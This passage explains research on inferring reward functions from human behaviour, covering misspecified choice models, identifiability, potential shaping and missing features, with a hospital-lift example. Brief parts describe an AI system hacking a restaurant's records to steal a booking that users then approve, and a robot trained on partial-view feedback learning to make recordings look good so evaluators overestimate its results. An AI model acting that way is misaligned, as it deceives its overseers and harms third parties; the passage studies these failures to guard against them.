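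A divergence of 0.001 is small. In the lift example, it arises if the engineer assumes that β is 1.07 instead of 1, and so expects nurses to choose the gentle lift 89.5 per cent of the time instead of 88.1 per cent. Few people would expect to know β that accurately.

These figures are ceilings, not estimates. The 95 per cent upper credible bound on the gap also bounds the loss of a robot that always uses the rough lift when both take equally long. If the engineer assumes β = 1.07, this bound fails in roughly 12 per cent of data sets with 100 choices and 42 per cent of those with 1,000. With β = 0.93 the divergence is about the same, but the bound fails in only 2 and 0.1 per cent of data sets respectively, because the engineer overestimates the gap. The formula ignores the direction of the error. With β = 5, κ is 0.83 and the ceiling passes 100 per cent at the third choice, so it provides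 no information.

Nor can anyone simply measure κ. It compares people's choices with the model's predictions under their true reward, which nobody has observed.

### Adversarial errors and ordinary ones

The ceiling limits how often a bound fails, but not how wrong the reward is when it does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about the size of that error when an engineer picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

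The discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how far to bend an elbow. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance ε, there is a demonstrator whose choices diverge from the model by less than ε in every state and whose most probable actions are the observed ones. Yet this demonstrator's true weights are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights.

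Hong and colleagues design this demonstrator around the data. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether the reward favours low or high numbers. People behave as the model predicts, except that someone with θ near 0 greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. A robot that sees this person pick 1 infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

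The interval is so narrow that the person seldom picks a number in it. If the divergence is at most one in a million per choice, by the formula above, 100 choices add at most 0.7 percentage points to a bound's failure rate. The theorem implies that a nearly correct model does not protect an engineer who happens to have one of the unlucky data sets, but it does not imply that bounds on policy loss will often be false for people whose choices diverge this little from the model.

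The encouraging theorem averages over data sets. It requires strong log-concavity, which means that as the weights vary, the log-probability of each action curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. It also assumes that, with the right human-choice model, the data would single out the true weights. Under those conditions,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × KL

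where KL is the divergence at the true weights, averaged over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit. In the example of the lifts, if the engineer knows that the gap is at most three minutes in either direction, c is about 0.043, and a divergence of 0.001 allows an error of 0.22 minutes. The actual error with β = 1.07 is 0.13. Without any limit on the gap, no positive c exists, because the logistic curve flattens out as the gap grows.

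Strong log-concavity also fails if an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid world in which moving up is best when the weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the theorem when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

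Their experiments support the encouraging theorem. In three grid worlds, a simulated person wanted to reach a goal of unknown value and could settle for a smaller reward nearby. Some simulated people underestimated how often a move would go astray, and others cared too much about immediate reward. In each case, the error in the inferred value shrank as the simulated person's behaviour came closer to the assumed model. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. There, the robot had to infer the pad's position from flights by simulated players who had a wrong idea of the physics or too little training.

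Ten people then played a version of Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate their pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. As they gradually moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

This is good evidence that ordinary human errors need not have the same effect as adversarial ones. But every experiment had only one unknown number, so two different rewards were unlikely to explain the same behaviour. The experiments also measured errors in the reward, not policy loss or coverage. Hong and colleagues point out that errors in the reward can't be used to bound performance without knowledge of the environment where the robot will work, because in some environments a small disagreement about the reward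 leads to a large difference in performance.

### Which errors leave the ranking of policies intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define robustness exactly and assume unlimited data. Let f be the assumed human-choice model and g the true one, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. They call f robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

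1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so an engineer who explains the behaviour with f finds a reward equivalent to the true one.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards are also equivalent, so f would work if it were correct.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are different.

Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model is robust whenever people take every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability. This condition allows many kinds of human error. With unlimited demonstrations from such people, a robot that adopts the best policy for the inferred reward has no policy loss. A bound on the loss of any other policy could still be false, because the inferred reward may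 not correctly measure how much worse that policy is.

The Boltzmann model meets the stricter standard only if nothing except β is wrong. The assumption that people always act optimally meets neither standard if it is wrong in any way.

The tolerance of a wrong β does not extend to the example in which β = 5 led the robot to choose the wrong lift, because the engineer had fixed the penalty for a minute of delay in advance. If the engineer had also inferred that penalty from the nurses' choices, the values of gentleness and delay would both have been underestimated by a factor of five, and the robot would have traded one against the other correctly. Brown and Niekum also fix the scale of the reward, by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, so a wrong β cannot simply cancel out in their method. With β = 50, their bounds were often too low for a noisy demonstrator.

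Under the equivalence standard, a reward that is almost right counts as wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far apart two rewards are, using a distance called STARC. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. A STARC distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs of rewards have a distance near 0.5.

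They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by the ordinary distance between weights. Multiplying every weight by 100 gives a distant reward with the same ranking of policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close and rank policies in opposite orders. STARC does limit policy loss. If a robot optimises R₂ when the true reward is R₁, its loss is at most

U × (best value − worst value) × STARC(R₁, R₂)

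where the values are those of the best and worst policies under R₁, and U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. Skalse and Abate also object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, so the assumption of a single best fit is unrealistic, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds.

Using this distance, they find that inference is highly sensitive to error. No continuous human-choice model, including the Boltzmann one, guarantees a small STARC distance when the observed policy is slightly off. For example, one nurse might value a gentle lift at 0.01 minutes and another might dislike it by the same amount. With β = 1, the first chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per cent, a difference of half a percentage point even though their rankings are opposite.

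The effect of this error on a bound on policy loss depends on the unit. A robot that confuses these two nurses loses 0.01 minutes per lift, which is trivial. Trinh and colleagues divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and acting at random, and on that scale the same robot has a loss of 200 per cent. A normalised bound is easier to interpret, but it is more sensitive to this kind of error when people are nearly indifferent.

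### A slightly wrong discount factor

Engineers often choose the discount factor γ somewhat arbitrarily. Both papers show that if the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, the standard models cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5.

Skalse and Abate explain this with a task in which a person can go straight to the end or stop at one place on the way. An altered reward adds a bonus of 900 for going to the stop and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty is worth 900 at the start, so it cancels the bonus and a person who discounts at that rate behaves as before. With γ = 0.89, the penalty is worth only 890, so the detour becomes more attractive by 10. An engineer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell the original reward from the altered one, although the two may favour opposite policies when γ is 0.89. Larger bonuses and penalties would make the difference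 arbitrarily large.

A wrong model of how actions lead to results causes the same problem. In another of their examples, a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. The person behaves identically under both, but on a floor that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. A robot that learns from nurses may have this problem, because its grip doesn't slip the way theirs does.

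Hong and colleagues, by contrast, show that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor grows at most in proportion to the error in that factor. Their bound is loose, at about 7.3 for four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89. But it shrinks to zero as the error in the discount factor does, and under strong log-concavity the error in the weights also shrinks to zero.

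Both results can be true because they allow different sets of rewards. The detour example needs a bonus and a penalty about a hundred times as large as the difference they produce. If no reward could exceed 1, a bonus of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 would shift the choice by only 0.01. Skalse and Abate (2023) acknowledge that their negative results may not hold for restricted sets of rewards, and they expect nearly equal discount factors to give similar rankings of policies.

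Designers restrict the set of rewards whenever they choose a feature space and a prior. A bound on policy loss can therefore hold even when γ is slightly wrong, but because of these restrictions, not because of the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate describe how to use such limits in a guarantee. Suppose the true reward lies in a set of likely rewards with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm always picks from that set when it can, and the human-choice model is robust within it up to a STARC distance of ε. Then the inferred reward is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying ε by U and the range of values would turn this into a bound on policy loss. Someone would still have to show that the model is robust to the errors that real people make.

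### How people's choices depart from the formulas

Recent reviews describe human preferences that depart more than slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can form cycles because different qualities matter most in different comparisons. A patient might prefer lift A to B because it is gentler, B to C because it is quicker, and C to A because it feels more dignified. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes such cycles as common in feedback from mixed groups of people and points out that a model with a single score per option cannot represent them.

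Even without cycles, a score fitted to people with different preferences may describe none of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, and that the fitted score depends on how the designers sample people and combine their answers. Suppose 60 per cent of nurses prefer lift A to B by 3 minutes and the rest prefer B by 3 minutes, all with β = 1. In the pooled data, A wins 59 per cent of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of 0.37 minutes in favour of A. With enough data, a robot that uses A reports a loss of zero, but the loss is 3 minutes for the 40 per cent of nurses who prefer B. If the engineer instead asks a group in which only 45 per cent prefer A, the fitted gap favours B.

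People may also judge something other than the total reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare two video clips by adding up the rewards in each. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports earlier evidence that a model based on regret fits a set of human preferences better and leads to rewards that agree better with what people want. Regret here means how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. For example, one clip might show a robot idling beside a patient who is already safely seated, and another might show it skilfully rescuing a lift that began badly. The idle robot may collect more reward, but someone who judges by regret prefers the skilful one. The 2025 paper proposes to reduce the error by keeping the assumed model and training people, or changing how they see the question, so that their answers fit it.

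Some designers replace human judges with language models, whose choices do not fit the formula either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 70 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this rule that sampling noise could not explain in every combination of language model and data set it tested. This result does not show how often people break the rule.

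Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well in training language models. But success in training is weak evidence for a 95 per cent bound on policy loss. A reward can improve a model's answers if it ranks most of them correctly, while the bound also requires the right differences in reward between answers and the right amount of uncertainty.

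The most serious errors are those that many people make in the same direction. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagines a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's records and puts the user's name on another customer's booking. The user sees only a confirmed table and approves. Dragan recommends keeping a full distribution over rewards, because it leaves open whether people like a feature or whether it merely accompanied something they liked. But she says this does not help with systematically biased feedback. If every user approves of the stolen table, each approval raises the posterior probability that people want it.

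## What human behaviour cannot settle

An engineer who finds out why users approve of a stolen table can try to correct the human-choice model. But even with a correct model and unlimited data, several reward functions may explain people's behaviour equally well. A reward function is identifiable only if such data would single it out. If two reward functions R₁ and R₂ give every choice the same probability, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, and the odds between the two stay where the designer's prior put them:

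P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

If a policy has a large loss under R₁ and none under R₂, the bound on its loss may depend on those odds permanently.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and asked which rewards would make the observed policy optimal. They found a large set of them, a problem they called degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition. A policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action *a*,

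(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of each next state when the person follows π or takes action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under π, so the condition means that no single departure from π leads to better states on average. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every way of lifting a patient is then optimal. Ng and Russell suggested, as a heuristic, choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from others.

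Suppose a nurse always lifts patients slowly, never quickly or roughly. If the nurse is optimal, the slow lift has the highest score. The quick lift might be almost as good and the rough one terrible, or the reverse, and we can't tell which from the nurse's behaviour. A bound on the loss of a robot that lifts quickly therefore depends on the prior over scores.

Occasional mistakes would help distinguish between possible rewards. If the slow, quick and rough lifts score 3, 2 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational nurse with β = 1 chooses the quick lift 26 per cent of the time and the rough one 4 per cent. Swapping the scores of the quick and rough lifts swaps these percentages. The zero reward no longer fits either, since it predicts that the nurse chooses each lift a third of the time.

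Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the same point about comparisons. Error-free comparisons show only which option is better, while comparisons with Boltzmann noise also show by how much. If nurses always prefer a gentle lift to a rough one and a rough one to a fall, their answers don't show whether a gentle lift is worth a 1 per cent risk of a fall. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

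Even Boltzmann-like behaviour is compatible with many reward functions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator also gains something from acting randomly. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The behaviour provides only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The missing 100 are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that for any guess at these values, exactly one reward function fits both the guess and the behaviour.

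A reward with only a few features usually can't represent most of these alternatives, so its weights may be identifiable. But this is again because the designer restricted the reward, not because the nurses' behaviour ruled the alternatives out.

### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change a reward without changing the behaviour is potential shaping. It gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* to

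R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state with a high Φ now brings a bonus, and leaving it incurs a penalty. Along a whole path, these terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path from the starting state s₀. The earlier example of a detour with a bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000 is potential shaping, with Φ equal to 1,000 at the stop and 0 elsewhere.

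Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the best policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve it is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

Boltzmann behaviour also cannot distinguish between rewards that differ by what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. The two rewards for walking on a slippery grid differed in this way, because they gave each action the same average reward but assigned different rewards to its possible results.

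Neither potential shaping nor redistribution affects a bound on policy loss while the environment stays the same. Potential shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the values of both the best policy and the robot's policy, so the difference between them does not change. Redistribution changes neither value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person, every reward that fits the data ranks all policies correctly. The result requires the robot to work in the environment where it learned, with the same discount factor.

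### When the robot's actions have different results

A robot that learns from nurses rarely meets that condition. Suppose a nurse's quick lift leaves the patient upright in the chair half the time and slumped the other half. We measure scores relative to the slow lift, which scores 0. If β = 5 and the nurse chooses the quick lift 73 per cent of the time, the quick lift's average score is 0.2. An upright finish might score 1 and a slumped one −0.6, or the other way round, since the average is 0.2 in both cases.

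The robot is stronger, and its quick lift always leaves the patient upright. If it lifts quickly, its loss is 0 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second. Watching the same nurse for another year would not help to choose between the two rewards. Most people would reject the second at once, but because they already know that patients prefer not to slump.

Skalse and Abate prove that if an action's results change in even one state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some that rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite orders in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes. Skalse and colleagues show that where the results differ, redistribution can give the learned reward any average value in the new environment. Their proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result as well as the action itself.

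Data from a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose another ward has firmer chairs, and the quick lift leaves patients upright 80 per cent of the time. Nurses there would choose the quick lift 97 per cent of the time under the first reward and 20 per cent under the second, so observing a few lifts would usually be enough to distinguish the two rewards.

Amin and Singh show that a learner who can freely design environments needs only a few to identify an optimal agent's reward, apart from its units and the zero reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can fix the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states exactly when two environments differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse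 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends such guarantees to limited demonstrations. All these results assume that the demonstrators share one reward and that the engineer knows how they choose their actions.

### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of a known choice model. They call the link from a person's reward to their policy a planner, p, which includes all of the person's skills, habits and biases. Their argument has six steps:

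1. People depart from rationality in systematic ways, so an observer has to infer the planner as well as the reward.
2. At most, behaviour reveals the person's whole policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation.
3. A planner and a reward explain the behaviour if p(R) = π.
4. For every reward function there is a planner that gives π, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns π.
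5. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
6. A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

Suppose a nurse always lifts slowly and the robot does the same. Using the scores from the first ward example, three explanations fit the nurse's behaviour:

| Explanation | Slow lift | Quick lift | Robot's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational nurse who values gentleness | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0 |
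| Anti-rational nurse with the opposite reward | −0.78 | −0.48 | 0.30 |
| Nurse who lifts by habit and has no preference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that is optimal for R is the worst possible policy for −R, so its loss under −R is the whole gap between the best and worst values. If these are the only explanations, the 95 per cent credible bound on the robot's loss is 0 when the designer gives the anti-rational explanation a 4 per cent probability, and 0.30 when the designer gives it 6 per cent. Further observation of the nurse cannot change this. The robot could hedge by lifting slowly half the time, but its loss would be 0.15 under both the first and second explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for every policy, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

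The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity. For a single choice, changing β from 5 to −5 and reversing the sign of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Methods that use the formula assume β is positive.

### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The habit explanation adds only an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward of zero to that program, so it is among the simplest explanations.

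The anti-rational explanation is only two minus signs longer than the rational one, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them either. An explanation that matches our ordinary judgements about people is probably longer than the habit explanation, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Such an explanation would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

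Their result also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the right explanation takes a single character, but they would need to know the right explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the habit explanation.

### Assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

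One such assumption is that nurses do not systematically do the opposite of what they want. Few hospitals would dispute it, and it rules out the anti-rational explanation. Habits are a more realistic difficulty. If nurses always lift from the left, they may have a good reason, or they may have just learned it that way. A robot that lifts from the right incurs a loss in the first case and none in the second, and reasonable people could disagree about how likely each case is.

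Psychology can provide more realistic planners. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls as the delay grows, describes people better. However, psychologists also need normative assumptions to call something a bias. If people pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, this is a bias only if the number does not change what the chocolate is worth to them. Most of us would accept that it does not, but their purchases alone do not establish this.

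One could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want to win and have calculated the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, but only if they could tell what each part of it represents.

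Observing the person in more environments does not resolve this kind of ambiguity, because an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward matches their behaviour in all of them.

### Bias in only some situations

It is hard to believe that nurses are wrong about everything, but they may well be wrong about one group of patients. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, describes two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in a share α of situations, where human feedback is biased. In those situations, people prefer the better of two actions with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Let G be the average loss from using the best policy for the wrong world. Gaikwad proves that after n questions, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is no less than

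(G/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε)

If α is 5 per cent and ε is 0.1, this minimum falls from 0.17G after 100 questions to 0.004G after 1,000. But in Gaikwad's construction, no number of questions solves the problem, because the better action also differs between the worlds.

For example, suppose nurses choose the quick lift 60 per cent of the time for patients who cannot speak. They are right 60 per cent of the time if the quick lift is better for these patients, and 40 per cent if the slow lift is better. Their answers are the same in both cases, so asking more questions cannot show which lift is better. If a mistake causes the same loss, G, in both cases, any robot has an expected loss of at least G/2 in one of them. Gaikwad's minimum is still correct, but far too low.

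Gaikwad proposes a "calibration oracle", a source of information that flags situations where feedback is biased. According to the paper, a robot with this oracle could reduce its expected loss to 1 per cent of G by looking at about 4,600 situations, about 230 of them flagged, and following the majority of the answers in the flagged ones. But in the example, a flag on patients who cannot speak would not show whether the majority is right or wrong. The engineer also needs to know the direction of the bias. A direct measure of how these patients fare, such as a record of injuries after each kind of lift, could show this.

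### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People may also give misleading feedback because they cannot see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who compare recordings by the Boltzmann formula, scoring each one by averaging over what they believe may have happened.

Suppose a camera shows a lift from one side, so evaluators cannot see whether the patient's far arm is free or trapped. They believe it is free with probability 90 per cent. Let x be the score of a lift with the arm free and y the score with it trapped, both relative to a reference lift that evaluators can see completely. We can learn only the weighted average, 0.9x + 0.1y, from their comparisons. If this is 0.8, x might be 1 and y −1, or both might be 0.8. A robot that always traps the arm when it could keep it free has a loss of 2 under the first pair of scores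 and 0 under the second.

An engineer who assumes that evaluators see everything would give both lifts a score of 0.8. The robot then learns to make recordings look good. Lang and colleagues compare a policy trained this way with the truly best one. Unless each policy is optimal by the other's standard, the trained policy makes evaluators overestimate its results more, underestimate them less, or both. The robot may waste effort on reducing underestimation, for instance by pausing in the middle of a lift to show the camera a free arm.

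If the engineer models the evaluators' beliefs correctly, the two lifts need not both get the mistaken score of 0.8, but the engineer still cannot tell which of the two rewards is right. Lang and colleagues show that correct modelling identifies the value of each outcome, up to a constant, in some cases but not others. Here a second camera would be enough to distinguish the two rewards. So would recordings in which a mirror gives a blurred view of the far side and evaluators think a free arm only 50 per cent likely, because the average would then be 0 under the first reward and 0.8 under the second.

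### A set of rewards or a choice within it

Researchers often respond to ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward fits. Skalse and colleagues instead follow the econometrician Charles Manski and describe all the possibilities that the data and the stated assumptions leave open. For a safety bound, this means calculating the policy's loss under every reward that fits and reporting the largest loss.

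In the quick-lift example, suppose all scores lie between −1 and 1. The scores of an upright and a slumped finish must average 0.2, so an upright finish can score anything from −0.6 to 1. The robot's quick lift therefore has a loss of at most 0.6. The table compares this maximum loss with the credible bound under different assumptions, using a prior spread evenly within each range of scores.

| Assumption about an upright finish | Largest loss | 95% credible bound |
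|---|---|---|
| All scores that fit are equally likely | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 96% likely to be at least as good as slumped | 0.6 | 0 |
| Certain to be at least as good as slumped | 0 | 0 |

The nurse's behaviour is the same in every row. The credible bound falls from 0.52 in the first row to 0 in the second because the prior changes. The largest loss stays at 0.6 because the same rewards still fit the behaviour.

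With limited data, an engineer can calculate a 95 per cent confidence range for how often the nurse chooses each lift, then find the largest loss under any reward that fits a frequency in that range. This bound needs no prior over rewards, and its 95 per cent covers only the uncertainty from observing a limited number of lifts. It still needs a human-choice model. Without one, the opposite reward always fits too, and under that reward a policy that is optimal for the original reward has the largest possible loss.

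The bound on the largest loss may be too high to be useful, but the hospital can lower it by adding assumptions that people can judge. For example, a nurse or a patient can say whether finishing a lift upright is better than finishing it slumped, but would find it much harder to say whether a prior over thousands of reward functions is reasonable.

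## When something people care about is missing from the features

The largest loss over all rewards that fit the nurse's behaviour may be a less cautious figure than it sounds, because it covers only rewards that the designer's features can express, and patients may care about something else. The bounds on inferred rewards described so far all assume realizability, which for a linear reward means that some list of weights w makes w·φ equal to the true reward. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, make this their first requirement for a robot's representation of a task. They also consider it unrealistic to expect designers to list in advance every feature that may matter to people.

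### The term that no posterior sample contains

A reward that the features cannot express has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is zero whatever people do. The probabilities of the remaining rewards always add up to 1, even if all of them fit the demonstrations badly. Suppose two rewards start at even odds, and the observed demonstrations have a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a billion under the second. The first then has a posterior probability of 99.9 per cent.

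To see what this does to a bound, suppose the true reward is R = w·φ + vψ, where ψ is a quantity missing from the feature list and v is its weight. Write μ_φ and μ_ψ for the expected counts of each. The demonstrator then outperforms a policy π by

V(demonstrator) − V(π) = w·(μ_φ(demonstrator) − μ_φ(π)) + v(μ_ψ(demonstrator) − μ_ψ(π))

Every reward in the posterior has the form w·φ, so the calculation leaves out the term in ψ. The true policy loss is at least the full sum, including that term, because the best policy is at least as good as the demonstrator.

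Suppose a robot carries trays of tea through people's homes. Its features are trip time and the amount of tea spilled. The carers who teach it never break anything. The robot matches their average time and spillage exactly, but its elbow sticks out further than theirs and knocks over a vase on one trip in five. The term in φ is zero for every w, so the robot reports no shortfall. If the carers are also nearly as quick and careful as possible, the bound on the robot's policy loss is close to zero too.

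If the residents would accept a 30-minute delay to save a vase, v is −30, and the missing term is −30 × (0 − 0.2), or 6 minutes per trip. If the vases are heirlooms worth 300 minutes each, the missing term is 60 minutes. The reported bound is the same in both cases, and more demonstrations would not change it.

### Features that never vary and features that vary together

The carers may have taught the robot in homes with no vases within reach. They could not have broken any there, so their behaviour contains no information about v. Adding broken vases to the feature list would still be worthwhile, because the bound would then include the designer's uncertainty about v. If the prior for v is uniform between 0 and 60 minutes, so is the posterior, and the 95 per cent bound on the shortfall rises from 0 to 0.2 × 57, or 11.4 minutes.

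Alternatively, all the vases may have stood along the walls, where each step has a 10 per cent chance of knocking one over. If the robot counts steps near a wall, it infers from the carers' behaviour that each such step is equivalent to 0.1 × 30, or 3 minutes. The robot then keeps away from walls and breaks nothing. Its bound is correct in these homes, even though it penalises being near walls rather than breaking vases.

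The bound fails when a resident moves the vases to a table in the middle of the room. In general, if ψ equals c times a measured feature φ₁ wherever people taught the robot, the calculation leaves out

v(c μ₁(π) − μ_ψ(π))

where μ₁ is the expected count of φ₁. This is zero as long as the relation also holds where the robot works. For a robot that never goes near a wall but breaks a vase on one trip in five, it is again 6 minutes.

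### Detecting behaviour that the features cannot explain

A missing feature is easier to notice when it leads people to act in ways that no measured feature explains. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for such cases by inferring β together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. They keep the weight vector at length 1 because scaling up the weights would otherwise have the same effect as raising β. If some weights explain a demonstration well, the posterior probability is higher for those weights combined with a high β. If none do, it is higher for low values of β, which treat the behaviour as nearly random, and the distribution over the weights stays close to the prior.

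In the first test, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, the posterior was spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

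The experimenters then changed the starting position so that some paths around the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop, the same kind of mistake the tray robot made about the walls. Other people's paths avoided the body but not the laptop, and still gave a low β. After pooling all 12 demonstrations, the robot was less confident about the laptop than when people had really been avoiding it.

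A low β can also be a false alarm. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the path that scores best on that feature lowers it immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained even though the relevant feature was on the list. The 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify that feature.

The method also works for corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot estimates β from a single push:

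β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the measured features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. Someone who turns the cup upright may lower the arm slightly by accident. A much weaker push would have lowered it as far, so β is small and the robot barely changes its weights.

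In another study, 12 participants corrected a robot in four tasks, two of which involved a feature the robot lacked. The robot ended up significantly closer to the desired movement in those two tasks when it estimated β than when β was fixed. There was no significant difference in the other two. Participants also reported that their corrections had fewer unwanted side effects when the robot estimated β.

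Ignoring an unexplained push prevents the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright. A low β does not correct a bound either. The tray robot's term in φ is zero for every w, so the reported shortfall stays at zero even if the weights return to their prior. Treating a low β as a reason to stop and ask is safer, and is one of the uses Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong human-choice model.

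*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies records that lack something the demonstrator saw. It adds a hidden factor to each trajectory to represent the missing information, and uses the factor's size to judge how much is missing. As with β, the size is meaningful only after the designer has restricted how the factor enters the reward.

### Options that the person did not have

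People may also behave oddly because they lack an option that the robot assumes they have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the cheaper packet is easy to overlook. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

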